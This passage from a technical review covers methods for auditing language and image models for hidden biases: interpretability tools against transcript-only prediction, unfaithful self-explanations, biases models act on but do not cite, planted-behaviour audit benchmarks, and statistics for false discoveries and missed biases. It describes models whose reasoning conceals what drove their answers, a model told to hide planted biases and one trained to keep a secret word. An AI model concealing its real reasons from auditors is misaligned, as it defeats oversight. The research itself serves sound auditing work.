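or 13 points. A change of 50 points is almost four standard errors, while a change of 30 is only a little over two. The rule has a cost, though. A behaviour that occurs in 40% of answers can't fall by 50 points, so an edit that eliminates it doesn't produce a true claim.

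Karvonen and colleagues base the labels only on these measured rates. They do not treat the investigator's written explanations as ground truth, because many are probably partly wrong or leave out an important cause. In the Gemma example, the drop from 26 errors to 1 is a measurement, but the claim that Gemma relies too heavily on names that suggest a range is a generalisation from several measurements, and a further edit could contradict it.

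### Three tools against the transcript alone

The claims provided a test of whether tools that read a model's internal activity help explain its natural behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had no other information. In each of the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of the three tools that had helped in auditing games: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a sentence or more describing the model's activity at a chosen word.

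The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with Opus and two other predictors.

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. Changing the number of tool calls or words examined per call did not help. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

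The tools' output rarely connected a cause to its effect. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's output on 479 true claims. A language-model judge found an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only three (0.6%). Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the transcript.

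Some output made predictions worse. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor lowered its estimated probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

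A tool might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody has considered. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which researchers had used natural-language autoencoders to explain odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they provide little evidence that the tool found causes a person or language model would have missed.

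The comparison gave predictors read-only access, because changing the prompt would run the experiment whose result they had to predict, and changing the model's activity would come close to doing so. The study therefore did not test methods that switch features off, as SHIFT does. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable without an experiment.

Language models also filtered the claims, removing those with vague causes, more than one change, or results that did not reproduce. The tools still gave no uplift when tested on all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma, so the filters don't explain the result. The task is only a proxy, because anyone who can query the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the tools matter most where no clean edit exists, for example in deciding whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.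 Failure on easier questions is evidence that the tools would fail in those cases too, but it doesn't prove it.

### Models' explanations of their own answers

Asking the model why it gave an answer is easier than using any of these tools, but its explanation may be false. Turpin and colleagues gave the standard early demonstration of this in a 2023 paper. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, summarises their finding that models' written reasoning often justified stereotype-driven answers without mentioning the stereotyped feature.

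Later work often adds a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and removes it to see whether the answer changes. Karvonen and colleagues asked models to explain answers that a hint had caused. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint 9% of the time, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did so 38% of the time. When the hint was a user's opinion about whether somebody had behaved badly, the figures were 1% and 0%.

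These results don't make such explanations useless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, with and without the tested model's explanation. The researchers measured

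gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it provides 30% of the possible improvement (0.09/0.30). On this measure, actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Much of this gain may not depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A sensible argument for an answer apparently helps even if it comes from another model, perhaps because different models' answers tend to depend on the same facts.

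Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who trusted the explanation would have missed the apparent preference for saving women, although the two answers could also differ by chance.

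People can benefit from these explanations too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had people and language models predict a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Both groups became more accurate. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted more of the answers correctly without the explanation.

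On CHIVE's claims, by contrast, untrained models' explanations gave no uplift. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues mostly used orderly lists of facts and CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in messy conversations. An unsuspected bias is more likely to resemble the kind of problem CHIVE looks for.

Another approach is to have the model itself edit the input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines whether a model's proposed edit changes its answer, and whether the edit alters the words that people marked as relevant. An edit that changes the answer without altering those words would be a good lead for a bias search, because the answer would depend on something people consider irrelevant.

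### Training models to predict their own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, each on roughly 40,000 claims about its own answers. The models had to predict only whether an edit would change the behaviour. The researchers then tested them on hints, which the training had not included. The table gives the percentage of correct answers implied by the published error rates, and guessing would score 50%.

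| Model and kind of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: user's opinion | 50.0 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B: multiple choice | 50.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B: user's opinion | 50.0 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B: multiple choice | 59.0 | 72.0 | 79.5 |

Both models improved, probably by learning general patterns in the target model's behaviour that another model could also learn. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse experiment gave the same result. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models had learned to examine themselves.

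Training them to explain their behaviour in words worked less well. The trained Qwen3-8B's explanations cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, but also in 82% of the cases where it had not, so an auditor relying on them would get many false alarms. On CHIVE's claims, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuned models struggle to describe the factors they have correctly identified as influential.

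Training can also change the behaviour a model is learning to describe. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change without a particular cue, using labels from its behaviour before training. They penalised drift from that behaviour, but some remained. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for multiple-choice hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

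This is encouraging for developers, who could ask a model about a cue after further training without collecting new labels. However, Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single type of cue, and always named that cue in the question. Such a model can therefore confirm or reject only the cues that someone already suspects.

### Biases that models act on but do not mention

CHIVE's screener looks for answers that seem odd, so it would probably miss a model that approves slightly more loans for one group than another, because each decision might look reasonable by itself. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches for this kind of bias by comparing decisions across many applications. It looks for attributes that change a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites in its written reasoning.

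Their system sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. From these 30 examples, OpenAI's o3 proposes attributes that might sway a decision, without seeing the tested model's answers. For each attribute, another model rewrites applications into pairs, one version with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A judge model then rejects attributes whose pairs differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates. The tested model decides on both versions of each application and writes out its reasoning.

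Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence. Suppose a model reads 1,000 pairs and approves only the version with the attribute in 60 of them, and only the other version in 30. The effect is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired decisions, calculates

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

A value this large would occur about 0.16% of the time if the attribute had no effect. But the system tests many attributes, so it divides the usual 5% limit by their number. With 50 attributes the limit is 0.1%, so this effect would not count as statistically significant. The system begins with a small sample and enlarges it in stages, dropping unpromising attributes and using stricter limits for early results. This takes about a third less work than testing every attribute on the full sample.

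Finally, a language model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute as a factor in the decision. The system discards the attribute if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The loan and university applications were synthetic.

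| Task | Favoured by the model | Models | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Applicants with names or other cues associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Applications in good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
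| Loans | Applications in a formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| University | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| University | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every effect of gender favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. A model missing from a row may still have the bias. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, so the system excluded many attributes for that model without showing that they had no influence.

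About a third of the published 95% confidence intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the strict test. The researchers probably calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing and so makes them too wide. For Claude Sonnet 4's preference for ethnic minorities in loan decisions, the published interval extends 3.3 points either side of the estimate, while the paired test result implies a margin of about half that.

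In one example of that preference, a janitor applied for a loan and reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude rejected him, citing suspected fraud because the income was exceptionally high for a janitor. When it described him as African American, Claude approved the loan and cited the same income as a strength. Claude answered each version only once, at settings that allowed answers to vary between runs, so this pair only illustrates the bias. The evidence for it is the imbalance across 1,490 such pairs.

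Random variation also complicates the 30% limit. Suppose that 8% of pairs change in favour of an attribute and 4% change against it. If the changes against it are random, then about half of the changes in favour are probably random too, and the attribute explains only a third of all changed decisions. A model that cited the attribute exactly when it mattered would then barely exceed the limit. This is less of a concern for the paper's detailed examples, where the reasoning cited the attribute in only 1% to 12% of the changed pairs.

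### How well the search itself holds up

To test the system on known biases, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants according to 20 attributes. They told the model to hide the bias in half of the 80 tests and to state it in the other half. The system detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases, all in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. However, the system had already proposed these attributes itself, so the tests didn't measure how many biases it would fail to propose. Every test also included a bias, so they didn't measure how often the system would report a bias where none existed.

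The check for whether reasoning cites an attribute agreed fairly well with people. On 100 examples, it matched the human consensus 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. The kappa between two of the researchers was 0.74. When the check was wrong, it usually reported a citation where people saw none, an error that hides real biases but doesn't add false ones.

Five complete runs on the same model and loan applications found a gender bias every time, biases for good English and formal tone four times, and a bias for ethnic minorities twice. No run contradicted another, but a single run can miss a bias.

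Confounded edits are a greater risk to the new findings. In the paper's example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants a holiday to relax and have "some great times", while the formal applicant wants to take a family on a "much-needed" holiday. The formal version adds a family and a need, either of which could make a lender more sympathetic. The Spanish speaker's application also added experience in translating documents. A further control by Arcuschin and colleagues suggested that the preference for Spanish had an ethnic or cultural component beyond the value of knowing another language. Formal tone would need a stricter test, with the same facts in both versions.

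The size of an effect doesn't establish whether the attribute is a bias. To check how much the results depended on the wording of the edits, the researchers had a model rewrite the job applications three times for nine attributes and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. The four attributes that had counted as unmentioned biases in earlier runs, such as gender and Spanish, had an average effect of 1.6 points. The other five averaged 2.0 points, and they included willingness to relocate and level of education, which an employer may reasonably consider.

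The instructions to o3 partly steered its proposals. They told it to consider what a biased person might pick up on, and gave protected attributes as an example of factors that should not matter, so it is unsurprising that the system rediscovered gender and race, which earlier researchers had already found by hand in the same job applications. Spanish, good English and formal tone are better evidence of discovery, because the instructions did not point to them. It is also harder to judge whether relying on these factors is unfair. A lender might defend a preference for carefully written applications, while an applicant who learned English as an adult might call it discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to the system's users.

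## Checking a discovery when the full list of biases is unknown

Arcuschin and colleagues could test every attribute their system proposed, but they could not count the biases it missed. Most of the other studies have the same problem, although they differ in who did the work and what the researchers could check. The table compares nine cases across the five steps of discovery.

| Case | Proposing | Noticing | Naming | Judging it undesirable | Confirming | Ground truth | What people judged |
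|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, hospital tag | Software; researchers for concepts | Participants | Participants | Researchers, in advance | Researchers, by pasting the tag | Planted features | Whether to deploy the model |
| Sixt and colleagues, invented animals | Researchers | Participants | Researchers, with a fixed list | Researchers, in advance | Researchers, by redrawing one attribute | Planted biases and measured effects | Whether each attribute mattered |
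| Johnson and colleagues, slices | Software | Software and participants | Participants | Nobody | Researchers, by measuring accuracy | Accuracy on matching photographs | What the pictures in a slice shared |
| Bias-to-Text, TIBET and OpenBias | Captioner or language model | Software | Captioner or language model | Users | Retraining, or counts in generated pictures | Known labels or people's ratings | Whether a bias was likely or visible |
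| DeGrave and colleagues, skin lesions | Image generator | Dermatologists | Dermatologists | Dermatologists and researchers | Researchers, for tint only | None for most cues | How two versions of a lesion differed |
| SAIA, image models | Agent | Agent | Agent | Users | Agent, with new pictures | 130 planted models | Nothing |
| SHIFT, professions | Autoencoder | Software | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, by deleting features | Planted link with gender | Whether each feature suited the task |
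| AuditBench, language models | Agent | Agent | Agent | Researchers, in advance | Language-model judge, with the answer key | 14 planted behaviours | Nothing |
| Karvonen and colleagues, CHIVE | Language model | Language model | Language model | Nobody | Software, by editing prompts | Measured effect of each edit | Whether flagged behaviours were interesting |

Software proposed the candidates in most of the nine cases, and in SAIA, AuditBench and CHIVE it also identified and named the pattern. Software alone never decided that a model should not use a feature. Either researchers decided this in advance when they chose what to plant, people decided it afterwards, or the study did not address the question.

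The cases also can't be ranked by their headline figures, which measure different things. The 73% for DOMINO is the share of checkable hypotheses that were correct, while the 58% for AuditBench's best tool is the share of attempts that found a planted behaviour within ten guesses.

### What a clean audit is worth

If a tool reports that a classifier relies on a hospital tag, an experimenter can paste the tag onto other X-rays and check whether the classifier's answers change. Nobody can design such a test for a bias that the tool missed and no one has described. Experimenters therefore cannot calculate recall, the share of real biases that the tool finds, for a model in use, because they do not know the total number of real biases.

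Power is the probability that a search detects an effect that really exists. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) also call it ill-defined for open-ended searches, where nobody can list the true effects, and count true discoveries instead. As Johnson and colleagues point out, some earlier tests of slice discovery used only weaknesses that people had already annotated. Such tests measure how well a method finds known weaknesses.

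Without knowing its power, an auditor can't tell what it means to find nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a certain bias, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit has a power of 20% and finds nothing, the chance that the model has the bias is still

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

With a power of 90%, the chance would fall to 0.09.

Planted biases let an auditor measure an audit's power, but a few are not enough to measure it precisely. An audit with a power of only 74% would still find all ten planted biases about 5% of the time. The planted biases also have to resemble those the auditor is worried about. AuditBench's best tool worked far better on document-trained models than on conversation-trained ones, so testing it only on document-trained models would greatly overstate its power on conversation-trained models.

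Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model has learned to keep a secret word. An auditor can often find the word by picking a concept that is active as the reply begins but appears nowhere in the conversation. This strategy would miss the cause of Gemma's error about the random-number function, because that cause was in the prompt.

The chance of finding a bias also depends on its strength. In the hospital-tag study, the planted feature switched more than 85% of eligible predictions. Finding so strong a bias is weak evidence that a method would find one that changes 3% of loan decisions. The choice of inputs can also make a bias harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone checking a suspected tag with heatmaps to use images that contain it, and to compute the heatmap for the class that the tag indicates.

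### Controlling false discoveries

A system that proposes many candidates will find some that pass a test by luck. Suppose it tests 200 features, and the model relies on 10 of them. The test has a power of 80% and a threshold of 5%, so a feature that the model ignores still passes 5% of the time. The expected results are

true findings = 10 × 0.80 = 8

false findings = 190 × 0.05 = 9.5

More than half of the findings are false, even though the threshold is 5%. The threshold limits the rate of false alarms among features the model does not use, and here those outnumber the real biases 19 to 1.

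The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings. The standard way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It starts from each feature's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if the feature had no effect. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ k · α / m

where m is the number of tests and α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then reports the k features with the smallest p-values. For 200 tests and a limit of 10%, a list of four findings requires the fourth-smallest p-value to be at most 4 × 0.10 / 200 = 0.002.

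The next table applies four rules to the same 200 features, assuming that the test statistic follows a bell curve.

| Rule | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 54% |
| Threshold of 5% divided by 200 | 2 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg with a limit of 10% | 4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Threshold of 5%, then again on fresh data | 6.4 | 0.5 | 7% |

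Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, guards against even one false finding but misses most of the real biases. Retesting works well here because it collects more data where they are most useful. Only 17 or 18 features need a second test, which adds about 9% to the amount of testing. The second test must use new data, because features that passed by chance would pass again on the same data.

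A retest guards against chance results but not against a badly designed experiment. If only the formal loan applications mentioned a family, as in Arcuschin's example, a retest on new applications with the same flaw could seem to confirm a preference for formal tone when the model was actually responding to the mention of a family.

Agents complicate the statistics because they choose new hypotheses in response to earlier results, and may keep testing one until it passes. Madras and colleagues therefore use e-values, which average at most 1 when there is no effect. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after staking $1 against the claim that nothing is happening. A large sum is evidence of an effect, and the gambler can keep betting, so the e-values from successive rounds can be multiplied. One formula for converting a p-value is

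e = κ · p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.005 gives an e-value of about 7.1, and two such rounds give 50. The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the k strongest hypotheses if k times the weakest e-value among them is at least m/α. With 20 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, that product must reach 200, so four hypotheses with e-values of 50 would pass.

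Madras and colleagues tested language-model methods, some of them from AuditBench, on questions such as when an image model draws too many cats of one colour. Without statistical checks, between 40% and nearly 100% of the reported patterns were false. When the researchers kept half of the queries for retesting and applied the e-value procedure, the rate fell to around the 10% target, though it was higher on some tasks. But the methods then made 36% fewer true discoveries for the same number of queries. The researchers' own method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss because it doesn't have to fix the number of hypotheses in advance.

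Madras and colleagues had no full list of biases to check against, so they estimated the false discovery rate by trying to reproduce each pattern with 100 further queries. This shows whether a pattern exists for a particular kind of prompt, but not what causes it or whether it matters.

### Estimating what two audits missed

False-discovery control improves the list of findings but doesn't estimate what is missing from it. Biologists face a similar problem when estimating the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many animals in a later catch carry a mark. The same method is used in software inspections, where each inspector's list of faults takes the place of a catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin et al., 2004) dates this use to 1992.

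El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the basic formula:

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faults that the two inspectors found, m is the number they both found, and N is the estimated total. Suppose two independent audits find 12 and 10 biases, with 6 in common. The second audit found 6 of the first audit's 12 biases, so it presumably found about half of all biases. It found 10, so the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the audits found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, which leaves an estimated 4 unseen.

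With such small numbers the estimate is rough. In simulations of code inspections, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that a version by Chapman, which corrects for small samples, was the best guide to whether two inspectors should inspect again. It gives

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 19.4

with a standard error of about 3. The true total could easily be anywhere between the 16 biases already found and about 25.

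The formula also assumes that every bias is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a model has 20 biases, 10 easy and 10 hard, and that each audit finds an easy one 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. Each audit would find 10 on average, with 8.2 in common. The estimated total would be 100 / 8.2 = 12.2, and the audits together would have found 11.8, so the search would look almost complete even though 8.2 biases, nearly all of them hard, remained unseen. If neither audit could find the hard biases, they would not affect the estimate.

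Capture-recapture also tends to underestimate the number of defects in software inspections. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) found this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, which compared estimates with the known number of defects in requirements documents. No method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the method they recommend typically fell 27% short, even though it allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute underestimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes using the correlations between inspectors instead of assuming that they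 find defects independently.

Language-model audits are particularly likely to share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Using models from different developers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, but in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), error consistency was 0.78 between a Qwen and a Gemma model, but 0.52 between two Qwen models of different sizes. These studies tested models on answering questions and judging answers, not on searching for biases, but they give little reason to treat two language-model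 audits as independent.

Very different methods can cause the opposite error. The dermatologists who examined skin-lesion classifiers reported cues such as hair and pinkness, while G-AUDIT ranked the year and size of the image highest. With no findings in common, m is 0 and the formula gives no estimate. The overlap also depends on what counts as the same bias, since an image's year and its tint may both reflect how a clinic took its photographs.

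False findings also distort the estimate. Suppose three findings in each of the two example audits are false, and no false finding appears in both. The audits then have 9 and 7 real findings, still with 6 in common, and the estimated total falls from 20 to 10.5. Auditors should therefore confirm every finding before counting it, and treat the estimate as a warning that biases remain rather than as proof that none do.

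### The chance of meeting something new

A developer may care less about the number of unseen problems than about how often users will meet them. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next case will show a new type of failure:

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / cases examined

If 1,000 conversations contain 30 types of failure that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new type is 3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often a tester checks it. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the limit is low enough. On records of coding agents, bringing the limit below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions when every session had a correct label.

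This limit requires test cases that match real use, or that differ from it in a known way. It also requires a person or program to label each failure, and the limit will be too low if that labeller systematically misses one kind. This seriously restricts its use for biases, because many of them, unlike a deleted database, are not visible in any single session.

### A validation protocol

A sound test of a discovery tool combines several safeguards. Suppose a hospital wants to use an explanation tool to search a chest X-ray classifier for biases. It should first measure how many biases users find without the tool. One group would see X-rays sorted by the classifier's output, like the grid of invented animals, and another would see the same X-rays with explanations. The tool should be credited only with what the second group finds beyond what the first group does.

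The hospital should also train several control models without the suspected biases, because explanations vary even between ordinary networks. If the tool reports a hospital tag in a control model that ignores the tag, the report is a false alarm. If the tool reports some other feature, the hospital should test whether the model uses that feature before calling the report a false alarm, since a control model may have biases that nobody tested for.

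To measure power, the hospital would plant biases of several kinds and strengths, such as a visible tag, a blur and a weak association with the patient's sex. Some models should have more than one bias. The hospital should report power for each kind separately, because an average could hide a complete failure to detect blurs.

The raters who compare the tool's reports with the planted biases should not know which model or method produced each report. A language model can do much of this comparison if people check a sample and it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another.

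When the hospital examines its real classifier, it should test each reported bias by changing only that feature in new X-rays, while limiting the false discovery rate. If nobody can change the feature without changing anything else, as with most of the skin-lesion cues, the reported bias remains a hypothesis.

An experiment can show whether the classifier relies on a feature, but radiologists have to judge whether it should, preferably before they learn the experiment's result, so that it doesn't influence them. The hospital-tag study had most of the other safeguards, but the participant results it reported were deployment ratings, which mix these two questions.

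Software can train the control models, edit the inputs and run the statistics. People still have to choose which biases to plant, and the measured power will not cover any kind they overlook. They also have to check that each edit changes nothing else important. If the hospital claims that the tool helps radiologists, the test must include them, because a language model's success with the same explanations would not show that doctors can use them. Technical or medical expertise may not be enough to decide what is objectionable. For a loan model, that decision should involve applicants and regulators as well as the lender.
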